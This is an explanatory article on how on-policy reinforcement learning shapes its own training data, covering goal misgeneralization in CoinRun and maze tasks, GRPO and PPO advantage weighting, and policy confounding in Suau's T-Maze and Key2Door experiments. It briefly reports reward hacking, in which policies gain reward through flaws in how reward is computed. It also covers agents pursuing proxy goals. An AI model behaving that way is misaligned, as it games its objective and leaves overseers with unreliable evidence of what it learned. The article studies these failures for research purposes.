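# On-policy data in reinforcement learning and which concept distinctions get tested

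## How a reinforcement learner produces its own training data

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by letting it act and scoring the results with a number called the reward. In CoinRun, a simple platform game, the program steers a character from the left end of each level past enemies and obstacles, and its only reward comes from reaching a coin that is always at the right end. The program may learn to go to the coin or to go right, and its rewards would be the same either way.

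*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game CoinRun to measure how trained programs cope with unfamiliar levels. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained a program on levels where the coin was always at the end. When they then put the coin in random places, the program generally ignored it and ran on to the end of the level. Whether training can prevent this depends on which situations come up and what the program does in them, and in reinforcement learning the program's own behaviour helps to decide both.

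### Policies, returns and proxy goals

Papers in the field call the learning program an agent. The agent learns a policy, a rule that gives the probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ of each action $a$ in each situation $s$ (the papers say "state"). In most current systems a neural network computes these probabilities, so learning means adjusting the network's numerical weights, written $\theta$. A trajectory, or rollout, is the record of the situations, actions and rewards in one run of the policy from start to end. A CoinRun trajectory ends when the character dies or touches the coin, or after 1,000 time steps.

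Training aims to raise the return, which is the sum of the rewards from a given moment on. Most methods shrink later rewards by a discount factor $\gamma$, a number slightly below 1, for every time step of delay:

$$R_t = r_t + \gamma\, r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$, a coin worth 10 points adds about 3.7 to the return if it is 100 steps away and about 6 if it is 50 steps away. Quicker routes give higher returns, so policies tend to learn them.

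The designers of CoinRun want behaviour to depend on the position of the coin, which is the intended concept. The right-hand end of the level is a correlate, meaning a feature that accompanies the intended concept in the training data but can occur without it. A goal defined on a correlate, such as "reach the right-hand end", is a proxy goal if it earns high reward in training, even if it doesn't earn full reward. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a mouse that searches mazes for cheese. The cheese usually lies in the top-left corner, so "go to the corner" fails in a few mazes but scores almost as well as "go to the cheese".

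Reward can also correlate with things other than places. In another game from Langosco and colleagues, the agent earns reward only by opening chests, and each chest uses up a key, so collecting keys correlates with reward. When a policy keeps its skills in new situations but uses them to pursue a proxy goal, researchers call this goal misgeneralization.

### A dataset that moves with the learner

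Supervised learning, the method behind most image classifiers, starts from a dataset assembled beforehand. Each example pairs an input with the correct answer, and the examples stay the same whatever the network learns. A classifier that mistakes sheep for goats will be trained on the same sheep photographs in its next pass through the data. A designer who suspects that all the sheep are standing on grass can look through the photographs and add some of sheep on sand.

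A reinforcement learner has no list of correct answers. It finds out what an action earns by taking it, and its actions also determine which situations it meets next. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) give the example of a learner whose best action currently appears to be moving left. Samples from the left-hand side then dominate its training data, and if its preference switches to the right, samples from the right dominate instead. They warn that such feedback loops can leave the learner stuck with a poor solution.

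On-policy methods have this property in its purest form, because they train only on trajectories from the current policy. The policy acts for a while, the algorithm adjusts the weights based on the rewards, and the adjusted policy gathers new trajectories. The early batches are usually the most varied. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) describes how agents usually try out different actions at first, then converge on one way of behaving and experience the same transitions repeatedly. Late batches can therefore lack situations that early ones contained. A designer also cannot inspect the dataset in advance, as they could in the sheep example, because most of it does not exist until the policy acts.

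### The policy gradient and its weights

A theorem makes the dependence exact. Sutton, McAllester and colleagues, in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, proved that the expected return $\rho$ of a policy changes with its weights as follows:

$$\frac{\partial \rho}{\partial \theta} = \sum_s d^{\pi}(s) \sum_a \frac{\partial \pi(a \mid s)}{\partial \theta}\, Q^{\pi}(s,a)$$

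The term $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the value of an action, meaning the return expected after taking action $a$ in situation $s$ and following the policy from then on. The term $d^{\pi}(s)$ is the visitation weight, which measures how often situation $s$ occurs when the policy acts, with later visits discounted. The weights for all situations form the policy's visitation distribution. For each situation, the formula calculates how a small change in the network's weights would change the probability of each action, multiplies each change by that action's value, and adds the results. It then multiplies each situation's total by $d^{\pi}(s)$ and sums over all situations.

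The proof follows the two ways a change in the policy's weights affects the return: it alters which action the policy takes now and which situations it meets later. The value of a situation is the average of its action values, weighted by the policy's probabilities. Differentiating that average gives one term for the change in those probabilities and another for the change in the value of the next situation. Repeating this step along the trajectory leaves only terms for changed probabilities, one for each situation the policy can reach, weighted by the discounted chance of reaching it. For each situation $s$, those chances summed over time steps give $d^{\pi}(s)$.

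The gradient has no term for the change in $d^{\pi}$ itself, so an agent can estimate it just by acting, because the agent then encounters situations in roughly the right proportions. The agent takes only one action each time, so the estimate uses that action alone and divides by its probability to correct for favoured actions being taken more often.

If the policy never visits a situation, that situation's weight $d^{\pi}(s)$ is zero, so its term vanishes no matter how good or bad the actions there are. Rare situations can also be missing from most batches. If a situation occurs on average once in every thousand runs, a batch of 100 runs has only about a 10% chance of including it.

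A weight can be zero because the environment never produces the situation, as when no CoinRun training level has its coin in the middle. It can also be zero because the policy never goes there. A mouse that always turns right at the first fork collects no data about the left-hand passage, even though every maze has one. Designers can put right the missing coin positions before training starts. The neglected passage is harder to anticipate, because it depends on a policy that changes with every update. (The network uses the same weights everywhere, so updates made elsewhere can still change what it would do in the left-hand passage, but no reward from that passage guides the change.)

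### The advantage

Most current methods replace the action value in the formula with the advantage, which is an action's value minus the average value in that situation:

$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$$

Here $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the average of the action values, weighted by the policy's probabilities. Subtracting it leaves the exact gradient unchanged, because the action probabilities always sum to 1, so their changes cancel out. The subtraction also makes estimates from samples much less noisy.

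Suppose jumping at some ledge has a value of 6 and waiting has a value of 4. With raw values, sampling either action raises that action's probability, since both values are positive. If the policy picks each action half the time, the average value is 5, so the advantages are +1 for jumping and −1 for waiting. With advantages, sampling either action pushes the policy towards jumping.

The result also depends on how settled the policy already is. *Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) rewrites the advantage as the gap between an action's value and the average value of its alternatives, multiplied by one minus the action's probability. If jumping from the ledge is worth 2 more than waiting and the policy already jumps 99% of the time, the advantage of jumping is 0.01 × 2 = 0.02, while the rare sample of waiting has an advantage of −1.98. At 100%, the advantage of jumping is exactly zero. To learn from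 a situation, a policy must therefore both visit it and vary what it does there, because reward gives it no push if it always takes the same action, however often it visits.

### On-policy and off-policy methods

Research on these questions often uses two on-policy algorithms, PPO and GRPO. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO, which alternates between collecting a batch of data with the current policy and making several passes of updates on that batch. A clipping rule removes the incentive to move any action's probability far (typically more than 20%) from its value under the policy that collected the data. Langosco and colleagues trained their CoinRun agents with PPO. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO, a variant of PPO for language models. In GRPO, the policy writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and each answer's advantage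 is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. The survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes PPO and GRPO as the most prevalent methods for fine-tuning language models on rewards for final outcomes.

GRPO scores each of the policy's answers relative to its other answers to the same problem, with no outside standard of comparison. Suppose the policy writes eight answers to a mathematics problem, and a checker gives 1 to the two correct ones and 0 to the rest. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight answers are correct, or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero. *RePO* (2025) lists this as a limitation of GRPO and notes that it happens most with very easy or very hard tasks, or when the policy's answers have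 become too alike.

Off-policy methods can also learn from data that earlier or different policies produced. A well-known example is DQN, the Atari-playing system of Mnih and colleagues, which records the situation, action, reward and next situation at each step of play and keeps the last million records in a "replay memory". Each update uses a small random sample from this memory, so a single step may be used in many updates, long after the policy that took it has changed. Old records stay useful because DQN estimates the value of acting as well as possible from each situation onwards, which does not depend on which policy took the recorded step.

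A replay memory would help the mouse at the fork for a while. Its early, clumsy runs down the left-hand passage would stay in the data after it stopped going there, until newer records replaced them. Suau argues that this wider range of trajectories lowers the risk that an agent picks up accidental correlations from its usual routes. But the memory holds only experience that some policy has already generated, so it can't include a coin in the middle of the level if no training level had one there.

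### What it means to follow one concept and not another

A network follows the coin, rather than heading for the right-hand end, if its actions track the coin when the coin is somewhere else. For example, the agent climbs to a coin on a platform halfway along and turns back for one behind the starting point. This claim about behaviour doesn't require anything inside the network to resemble a person's idea of a coin. Behaviour in the ordinary training levels doesn't show which description is correct, because both predict the same moves.

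Counting successes can mislead, because an agent that runs right will hit some coins along the way. In a 2023 replication titled *CoinRun*, the trained agent collected the displaced coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The replication attributes the small difference to better avoidance of lava and monsters. The trained agent did not seek out the coin and kept moving right past it.

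The claim also depends on which alternative is being considered. An agent that ignores a displaced coin is not following the coin, but several other features still fit its behaviour. Langosco and colleagues considered whether their agent was heading for the tall wall at the end of each level or simply moving right. They had to run separate experiments to distinguish the two, and the results favoured "move right".

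## When reward can tell a concept from its correlates

Researchers moved the coin from its usual place and discovered that the CoinRun agent ignored it. Reward can correct this behavior only if the agent meets a separating situation during training, meaning one where following the intended concept and following a correlate call for different actions. For example, if the coin is on a high platform halfway along a level, the agent must climb to get it but run on underneath to reach the right-hand end.

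Such a situation is necessary but not sufficient. Reward tests the distinction between the coin and the right-hand end only if all five of these conditions hold in training. Each comes with an example in which it is the main condition missing.

1. The environment contains a separating situation. No ordinary CoinRun level does, so an agent could try everything there, with a perfectly accurate reward, and training would still not favour the coin. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses this case to explain goal misgeneralization.
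2. The policy reaches that situation. Suppose the designers add a cave under some levels, out of sight from above, with a second coin to the left of its entrance. A policy that jumps over the opening every time never gets to choose between left and right down there.
3. The policy tries both kinds of action in it, which provides contrast. If the coin is on the platform and the policy runs underneath on every attempt, it collects a long list of zeros and has nothing to compare them with.
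4. The intended action earns more reward. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives the example of an agent that judges whether code is correct, with a human engineer's opinion as the standard. Suppose the engineer overlooks a subtle bug. The agent may try both answers, but "correct" earns the reward, so training favours matching the engineer over judging the code.
5. All this happens often enough to shift the network's weights. If one level in 10,000 has a displaced coin, a run of 50,000 episodes includes about five of them. Even if the policy goes for the coin in half of those, the other 49,995 episodes reward it for heading right.

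How often training must separate a concept from its correlates varies by task. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that displacing the coin in 2% of levels was enough in CoinRun, whereas some of their own grid-world tasks needed about 10%.

### The conditions as a product

For a single decision, the conditions combine into one short formula. Suppose that in the separating situation the policy goes for the coin with probability $q$ and otherwise runs right, and that going for the coin earns $\Delta$ more on average. Suppose also that one adjustable number $z$ controls the choice through the standard S-shaped curve $q = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The slope of that curve is $q(1-q)$, so by the policy gradient theorem this situation pushes $z$ towards the coin with strength

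$$d \cdot q(1-q) \cdot \Delta$$

where $d$ is the situation's visitation weight. If the situation doesn't exist, or the policy never reaches it, $d$ is zero. If the policy always does the same thing, $q(1-q)$ is zero; it is largest, at 0.25, when the policy does each half the time. If both actions earn the same, $\Delta$ is zero, and if the reward favours the wrong one, $\Delta$ is negative and training pushes away from the coin.

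The remaining condition is that the product must be large enough. All situations share the network's weights, so this push competes with pushes from all the others. More separating levels can make up for a small $q$, but not for a $q$ of zero.

### Distinguishing and non-distinguishing levels

Abdel Sadek and colleagues give a formal version of the requirement that a separating situation exists, and they state it for whole levels. Write $R$ for the true reward, $\tilde R$ for a reward that pays for the proxy goal, and $V^{R}(\pi;\ell)$ for the expected return of policy $\pi$ in level $\ell$ under reward $R$. A level is non-distinguishing if

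$$\arg\max_{\pi} V^{\tilde R}(\pi;\ell) \subseteq \arg\max_{\pi} V^{R}(\pi;\ell)$$

A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal. It is $C$-distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls short of the best possible true return by more than $C$. With $C = 0$, every level is one or the other. With a larger $C$, some levels can be neither, because some proxy-optimal policies fall short of the best true return, but none by more than $C$.

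These definitions treat the two goals differently. Abdel Sadek and colleagues want to know whether training in a level discourages a policy from pursuing the proxy goal at the expense of the true one. The reverse question doesn't matter to them because the policy never receives the proxy reward in training.

Suppose the cheese in a maze lies in a corridor that is the only route to the top-left corner, and suppose for now that the mouse can keep walking after eating it. The fastest route to the corner then passes over the cheese, and its first stretch is also the fastest route to the cheese. Every policy that is optimal for the corner is therefore optimal for the cheese, so the level is non-distinguishing. But a policy can be optimal for the cheese without being optimal for the corner, since the mouse can take the fastest route to the cheese, eat it and then sit still.

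*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* uses a symmetric definition, under which a training environment is ambiguous between two goals if both have the same set of optimal policies throughout training. By this definition the corridor isn't ambiguous, because sitting still is optimal for only one of the goals. But a corner-seeking mouse earns full reward in the corridor every time, so reward there can't correct it. The asymmetric definition is therefore more useful for deciding whether reward can remove a proxy goal.

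In the actual mazes of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, however, eating the cheese ends the episode, which reverses the classification. A mouse in the corridor can no longer reach the corner, so every policy earns zero for the corner and is therefore optimal for the proxy goal. This includes a policy that never moves and so gets no cheese, which makes the level distinguishing. If there is a way round the cheese, a mouse that is optimal for the corner takes that route and misses the cheese, so that level is also distinguishing.

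A mouse that has learned to head for the corner would probably walk down the corridor and eat the cheese by accident. It would earn full reward, so training on this level would not correct its goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call such a level "possibly proxy C-distinguishing", meaning that some policies that are optimal for the proxy goal lose reward in it, but a particular one may not.

Moving the cheese away from the corner doesn't always make a level distinguishing either. Their generator puts a wall in each square with probability 25%, which sometimes cuts the mouse off from the cheese. No policy can earn reward on such a level, so it is non-distinguishing. Their counts include these levels as distinguishing, so they slightly overstate the share of levels that could correct the mouse.

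The definitions compare optimal policies and leave out what the learner does, so a training set can be full of distinguishing levels and still fail to test the distinction if the policy never tries the other course of action. The definitions also take the true reward as given, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues explicitly assume that it is reliable in distinguishing levels.

### Learning nothing from identical rewards

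GRPO shows most clearly why contrast matters. Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, derive its update from the policy gradient theorem. Leaving aside the division by the standard deviation, the update from a group of $N$ attempts is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (r_i - \bar r)\,\psi_i$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of attempt $i$, $\bar r$ is the group's average reward, and $\psi_i$ is the direction in which to change the weights to make that attempt more likely. If every attempt earns the same reward, each $r_i - \bar r$ is zero and so is the update. (Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't change this, because implementations add a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero.) So if all sixteen attempts run past the coin, the policy doesn't change.

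Now suppose one of the sixteen attempts takes the coin, with a reward of 1 for taking it and 0 otherwise. Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, calculate that the lone success gets an advantage of $\sqrt{15}$, or about 3.87, compared with 1 for each success in a group with eight successes and eight failures. GRPO thus weights a rare success heavily, but the model still learns less from the whole group than from the balanced one, where the eight successes have a combined weight of 8. *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) likewise finds that GRPO's gradient is largest when half the attempts succeed.

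These weights depend only on the number of successes, so a correct guess counts as much as a correct answer reached by reasoning. Wang and colleagues worry about this in language models trained with GRPO, because guessing on a question with four options gets about four of sixteen answers right. They classify about 56% of the problems in one widely used mathematics training set as having answers from a limited range, although for most of these a random guess would rarely be right.

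In CoinRun too, agents can hit the coin by accident, so a group can contain both rewards and zeros even though no attempt went for the coin. The update then reinforces whatever the lucky attempts did, much of which was running right. Mishra and colleagues point out that GRPO also gives every step of an attempt the same credit, so it can't single out the jump that reached the coin. A difference in rewards helps tell the two goals apart only if it comes from a difference in what the agent was heading for.

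### Disappointment without direction

PPO instead trains a second network to predict the return from each situation. The advantage measures how far the actual return departs from that prediction, which lets the policy learn something from identical rewards, at least for a while.

Suppose the prediction network has seen mostly ordinary levels and expects 8 points in a level where the coin is on the platform. The policy runs under the platform and earns nothing. The advantage is about −8, so the update makes running right less likely, but it doesn't show which action would have worked. If the policy runs right 98% of the time and climbs or turns back 1% of the time each, the update raises the probabilities of climbing and turning back by the same amount, at least in a simple policy that stores a separate score for each action. Only an attempt that reaches the coin can favour climbing over turning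 back.

Rewards that are lower than expected can still help by keeping the policy varied. In *Beyond variance reduction* (2020), Chung, Thomas and colleagues studied a task with three actions worth 1, 0.7 and 0, where the policy at first chose the best one less than 1% of the time. They compared several baselines, which are numbers the algorithm subtracts from each reward before updating. With a low baseline, most rewards are still positive after the subtraction, so the policy tends to repeat whatever it has just done, and some runs settled permanently on the action worth 0.7. When the baseline was the policy's average reward, the runs ended at the best action, though sometimes slowly. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) later proved that such a baseline can guarantee eventual convergence to the best policy.

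These results are for one update rule, natural policy gradient, and the experiment had one situation and three actions. In a platform game, reaching a coin may take dozens of well-timed moves, so making one move slightly less likely won't often lead the policy to the coin. The effect is also temporary. Once the second network learns that this policy gets no reward on levels with a displaced coin, it predicts zero and the advantage disappears. GRPO lacks even this temporary effect because its baseline is the group's own average.

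### A worked example

Very little of a training run may bear on the distinction. Suppose, for example, that the coin is away from the right-hand end in 2% of levels, and that in those levels the policy goes for the coin in 1% of attempts and always gets it. Of 50,000 episodes, about 1,000 take place in those levels, and the agent takes the coin in about 10 of them. The other 49,990 or so contain no evidence that following the coin earns more reward than running right.

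If training uses GRPO with groups of 16 attempts at the same level, a group in a separating level contains at least one success with probability

$$1 - 0.99^{16} \approx 0.15$$

The 50,000 episodes make 3,125 groups. About 62 of these groups are in separating levels, and about 9 of those contain a success to learn from.

Kim and Barke (2026), in *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning*, give a general formula for the probability that a group of $N$ attempts contains both successes and failures. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, it is $1-(1-p)^N-p^N$. For groups of 128 and a success rate of one in 10,000, about 98.7% of groups have no such mix and so produce no update. In this case they calculate that the variance of the update is at least 77.6 times the square of its average size, so any particular training run may go a long time without a learning signal.

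Increasing the number of attempts per level from 16 to 64 raises the chance that a group contains a coin run from 15% to 47%. More attempts also make behaviour that designers don't want more likely to appear. In experiments on coding tasks, *SimHack* (2026) found that more attempts per prompt can make reward hacking start earlier, meaning that the policy gets high reward through a flaw in how reward is computed, without doing the task. It suggests that a larger number of attempts is more likely to include a rare hack, which training then reinforces.

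The 1% is unlikely to stay constant. In the other 98% of levels, running right earns the coin, while wandering earns it later or not at all, so updates on those levels make running right more likely. Levels with a displaced coin look much the same to the network, so running right probably becomes more likely there too. If nothing else changes, the figures shrink as follows.

| Chance of going for the coin in a separating level | Coin runs in 1,000 separating episodes | Chance that a group of 16 contains one | Such groups, out of about 62 |
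|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 81% | 51 |
| 1% | 10 | 15% | 9 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 1.6% | 1 |
| 0.01% | 0.1 | 0.16% | 0.1 |

Research on language models supports the general trend. Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, analysed how training changes a policy's entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads its choices. Entropy falls when training reinforces a likely action and rises when it reinforces an unlikely one. A competent policy's most likely actions are usually the ones that earn reward, so entropy tends to fall. *Rewarding the Rare* (2026) observed a steady fall under GRPO in three families of language models. *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026), which trained agents to operate phone interfaces, found that groups with identical rewards persisted throughout training and tended to become more common.

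None of these studies measured how often a policy tries a different goal, so the rate of decline in the table is an assumption. The decline is also not inevitable. Petrenko and colleagues found that entropy stayed stable with a version of PPO's clipping rule that lets an action's probability rise by up to 28% in an update but fall by only 20%. Rare separating levels can also be enough, as the 2% mixture in CoinRun shows. One likely reason is that an untrained policy moves almost at random and hits displaced coins fairly often, so those rewards compete with the preference for running right from the beginning.

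The timing of those early successes matters because the process reinforces itself. In the simple two-way choice, the push towards the coin is proportional to $q(1-q)$, so it becomes about ten times weaker when $q$ falls from 1% to 0.1%, while the ordinary levels keep rewarding the run to the right. When $q$ is 0.01%, there is less than a 10% chance that another 50,000 episodes will include even one attempt that goes for the coin.

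## Correlations created by the policy itself

CoinRun's designers put the coin at the right-hand end of every level, so the correlation between the coin and that location existed before any agent played. A policy can also create a correlation in an environment that has none, by behaving regularly. Suau and colleagues give the example of an office robot that fetches coffee and makes copies. It can reach the coffee machine by a direct corridor or by a longer route through the printer room. The trained robot takes the corridor, so it enters the printer room only when someone wants copies. When the corridor is blocked, the robot goes through the printer room to get coffee but makes copies instead.

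The link between the printer room and orders for copies comes from the robot's preference for the shorter route, not from the building itself. Suau and colleagues call this policy confounding, which is a correlation between observations and reward that exists only because the policy keeps to certain trajectories. A designer who searched the building for misleading patterns before training would find none, since a robot can stand in the printer room with an order for coffee. The robot fails in a situation that was always possible but that it had stopped visiting. Suau and colleagues call this kind of failure a lack of out-of-trajectory generalization.

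### The Frozen T-Maze

Their main example is a small maze with a green goal and a purple goal at the far right. At the start, the agent receives a green or purple signal. Reaching the goal that matches the signal earns +1, and reaching the other earns −1. Each step gives a reward of −0.1, so shorter routes score higher. The agent observes its location at every step but the signal only at the start. It can still use the signal later because the network receives a stack of its recent observations.

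An untrained agent wanders and may reach the right-hand side by any route with either signal. It needs the signal there, because an agent that ignored it would pick the correct goal half the time and average zero reward before step penalties.

With practice the agent finds the shortest routes. Suppose it learns to immediately go up after a green signal and down after a purple one. Being in the upper row then always goes together with having seen green. The agent can forget the signal after its first move, choose the goal by location alone, and still score perfectly. This works only if the two routes don't overlap. The maze has other routes just as short, and an agent that mixed them would still need the signal.

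The signal is the intended concept here, and the location is its correlate. Standing in the upper row after a purple signal is a separating situation, because the signal indicates the purple goal and the habit leads to the green one. The maze still contains this situation, but the policy no longer reaches it. If the agent strays into the wrong row in 1% of episodes, remembering the signal there changes the reward from −1 to +1, minus any reward lost by crossing over, so the memory adds at most 0.02 to the expected return per episode. If the agent never strays, the memory adds nothing.

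To find out whether real agents lose the signal, Suau and colleagues trained them with PPO in the ordinary maze and then tested them with a patch of ice in the middle. The ice makes an agent in the upper row slide to the lower row, and vice versa. After sliding, the agents could no longer choose the correct goal, and their average return dropped. The ice is new, but it only moves the agents to places they could have walked to in the original maze.

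### Representations that hold only where the policy goes

Suau and colleagues give a mathematical account of what such an agent has lost. They describe a situation as a set of variables, which in the T-Maze are all the locations, signals and actions so far. A state representation, written $\Phi$, keeps some of these variables and drops the others, so situations that differ only in the dropped variables look the same. The representation is Markov if dropping them costs nothing in prediction. For every situation $s$ and every action $a$, with $s'$ standing for the next situation, it must satisfy

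$$R(s,a)=R(\Phi(s),a) \quad\text{and}\quad \Pr(\Phi(s')\mid s,a)=\Pr(\Phi(s')\mid \Phi(s),a)$$

The first equation requires the kept variables to determine the reward of each action. The second requires them to predict their own next values as accurately as the full situation would. A Markov representation is minimal if removing any variable would make it non-Markov. In the T-Maze, the minimal one consists of the initial signal and the current location.

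The weaker version, called $\pi$-Markov, requires the same two equations to hold only in situations that the policy $\pi$ visits, and only for actions that it sometimes takes there. For the agent that goes up after green and down after purple, the location alone is $\pi$-Markov from the second step on. A policy that never moves always gets the same reward in the same place, so even a representation with no variables is $\pi$-Markov for it.

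The definition of confounding uses the do-operator, a notation from the study of cause and effect that separates observing a value from setting it. Anyone who observes the trained agent at the green goal can predict a reward of +1, because this agent only goes there after a green signal. Suppose instead that someone picks up an agent and places it on the green goal, which the notation writes as $\mathrm{do}(L=\text{green goal})$. The signal could have been either colour, so the reward could be +1 or −1. A policy confounds a representation if observing and setting the kept variables give different predictions somewhere:

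$$R^{\pi}(\Phi(s),a)\neq R^{\pi}(\mathrm{do}(\Phi(s)),a)$$

or the corresponding inequality for the next values of the kept variables.

Suau and colleagues prove that if a representation is good enough for the situations a policy visits, but leaves out a variable that the minimal Markov representation needs, then the policy confounds it. The proof is by contradiction. If the policy did not confound the representation, the representation's predictions would also hold after interventions, which means in every situation with the same values for the variables it keeps, visited or not. The representation would then be Markov in the full sense, which is impossible because it is smaller than the minimal Markov representation.

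The theorem concerns representations that would be good enough for a policy. It doesn't imply that a network will learn one, which has to be tested by experiment.

Confounding can also bring irrelevant variables into an agent's representation. Suau and colleagues describe a grid in which the agent observes both its location and a clock. If it always starts in the same cell and makes the same moves, it can infer its location from the time and choose every move by the clock. No minimal representation contains the clock, because after a single wrong step the agent can no longer infer its location from the time. They also cite earlier reports of agents whose actions depended on game timers or background clouds, and of Atari programs that scored well by memorizing sequences of moves in games that always began identically.

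*Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example with colours. An agent must reach the centre of a cross-shaped grid, and it trains on four versions, each with its own background colour and starting arm. On the best route in each version, the colour goes with exactly one correct move, so the agent can learn "on this colour, go left". But the agent can also walk to the other arms in any version, and across all the places it can reach, colour and correct move are unrelated. Over 100 training runs, PPO solved all four versions perfectly but failed when the background had a new colour. Agents that explored first, and so trained from a wider range of starting places, coped with the new colour. The paper describes policy confounding as complementary to its own account. The T-Maze agent drops a variable it needs, while the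 agent on the cross learns to use an irrelevant one.

### Learning the signal and then losing it

Suau and colleagues compared PPO with the off-policy method DQN in the T-Maze and two other grid worlds, averaging results over ten training runs that differed only in their random seeds. During training, they repeatedly tested each agent in the original environment and in an altered version that forced it off its usual route.

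In Key2Door, the agent must collect a key near the start of a corridor and then open a door at the other end. It observes only its location, so it has to remember whether it has collected the key. After training, it always has the key when it nears the door, so it can rely on its location instead of remembering. The altered version of the task starts the agent one cell from the end, without the key.

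Diversion tests whether the problem depends on memory. The agent crosses a two-row grid and always observes its column and row. Its best route stays in the top row, which makes the row variable redundant. In the altered version, a sign in the middle forces the agent down to the bottom row.

In all three environments, PPO's returns on the original and altered versions rose together at first. As the agent committed to one route, its return on the altered version began to fall. DQN, by contrast, stayed at the best possible score on both versions long after it had settled. PPO's drop occurred in Diversion too, so the cause can't simply be that agents are bad at remembering.

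The rise before the fall matters for understanding which distinctions the reward tests. Before training and at several points during it, Suau and colleagues gave the T-Maze network the same stack of observations twice, switching the signal from green to purple the second time, and measured how much the action probabilities changed. Before training, the signal had almost no influence. After 10,000 steps it had a strong influence at the top right, where the agent has to choose a goal. That influence was weaker after 30,000 steps and gone after 100,000. Over the same period, the signal's influence grew at the starting cell, where the agent decides whether to go up or down.

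Reward at first tested the distinction between signal and location, and the agent learned it. The agent's own progress then ended the test, and the agent unlearned the distinction. A designer who found that the policy followed the signal after 10,000 steps could not have assumed that it would still do so after 100,000.

The network's shared weights make this loss possible. In a table with a separate entry for every possible history, the entries for "upper row, purple signal" would stay the same after the agent stopped going there. Suau and colleagues argue that an agent has no reason to pick up such correlations while its policy is still changing, even if its data is narrow, and that the danger usually begins once it has committed to a particular policy. They suggest that if the danger begins earlier, it may also keep the agent from improving further.

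### Keeping other routes in the data

If narrow data causes the problem, adding other trajectories should relieve it. DQN's replay memory does this automatically while it still holds old experiences. Suau and colleagues compared a memory of 100,000 experiences with one of 10,000. On the altered T-Maze, DQN kept performing well with the large memory, but its performance fell with the small one. It also did worse with the small memory in the other two environments.

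The timing explains why. DQN began by acting entirely at random and reduced its rate of random actions to zero over the first 20,000 steps. From about step 30,000, a memory of 10,000 records therefore held only actions the policy had chosen, so the off-policy method was in effect training on-policy. The larger memory kept its earliest random actions until step 100,000.

Continued random behaviour can make up for a small memory. In the T-Maze, a memory of 10,000 records was enough when DQN kept choosing a random action 10% of the time until the end of training. About 1,000 of those records were then random moves, even long after the policy had settled. PPO has no such fixed rate of random actions, so Suau and colleagues changed the environment to replace 20% of the agent's actions with random ones. PPO's performance in the T-Maze then no longer fell after the agent converged. Random actions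 also helped in Diversion.

In Key2Door they did not help enough, probably because an agent must stray further before it meets the separating situation. In the T-Maze, one wrong move near the start can put the agent in the wrong row. In Key2Door, the agent starts close to the key and must wander the whole length of the corridor without picking it up. Suau later calculated how rare this is in a version of the corridor with two possible moves, left and right. An agent that makes the best move 90% of the time has the key on 99.9% of its visits to the cell next to the door. Replacing 20% of a perfect agent's moves with a random choice between left and right gives exactly this 90%, because half of the random moves are also the best ones. Even with this much noise, the agent almost never reaches the door without the key, which is the situation that would show it why the key matters.

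More noise would eventually produce it, but noise also changes the task. If an agent walking along a cliff edge sometimes stumbles, its best route is further from the edge. Suau and colleagues mention this limit and add that random actions can be unacceptable where safety matters.

Chung and colleagues reached a related conclusion from theory. They argue that on-policy sampling can compound errors, because a bad update produces a worse policy, which then collects data that leads to more bad updates. They proved that their algorithm converges to the best action if it samples every action with a large enough probability at each step, which separates the data from the policy's current preferences. Their proof covers only choices in a single situation. In Key2Door, some sequences of moves can still be too unlikely even when each individual move is likely enough.

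### How the advantage weighs rare events

Suau's later work, *Breaking Habits*, found some protection in the advantage function itself. For a given gap in value, an action's advantage shrinks as the action becomes more likely, and Suau also proved a general form of this rule for a network that treats several situations as the same:

$$A^{\pi}_{\Phi}(s,a)=\bigl(1-P^{\pi}(s,a\mid\Phi(s))\bigr)\bigl(Q^{\pi}(s,a)-\tilde Q\bigr)$$

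Here $P^{\pi}(s,a\mid\Phi(s))$ is the frequency of the state-action pair $(s,a)$ among all pairs that occur in states the network represents the same way. $\tilde Q$ is the average value of the other pairs, weighted by how often they occur. The more common a pair is, the smaller the first factor, and the less the pair counts in the update.

In the later version of Key2Door, the corridor has cells numbered 0 to 6, the agent starts in cell 2, and it can now observe directly whether it has the key. Opening the door gives a reward of 1 with the key and 0 without it, and each step subtracts 0.01. Suppose the network uses only the location, and the agent is in cell 6, next to the door.

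If the agent moves at random, it has the key on 83.2% of its visits to cell 6 and goes right on half of them, so "has the key and goes right" makes up 41.6% of what happens there. The value of this combination is 1 and the others average about 0.477. Its advantage is therefore $(1-0.416)\times(1-0.477)\approx 0.305$. Suau calculated how this changes as the policy improves:

| Chance of making the best move | Visits to cell 6 with the key | Advantage of going right with the key | Advantage of going right without it |
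|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83.2% | +0.305 | −0.695 |
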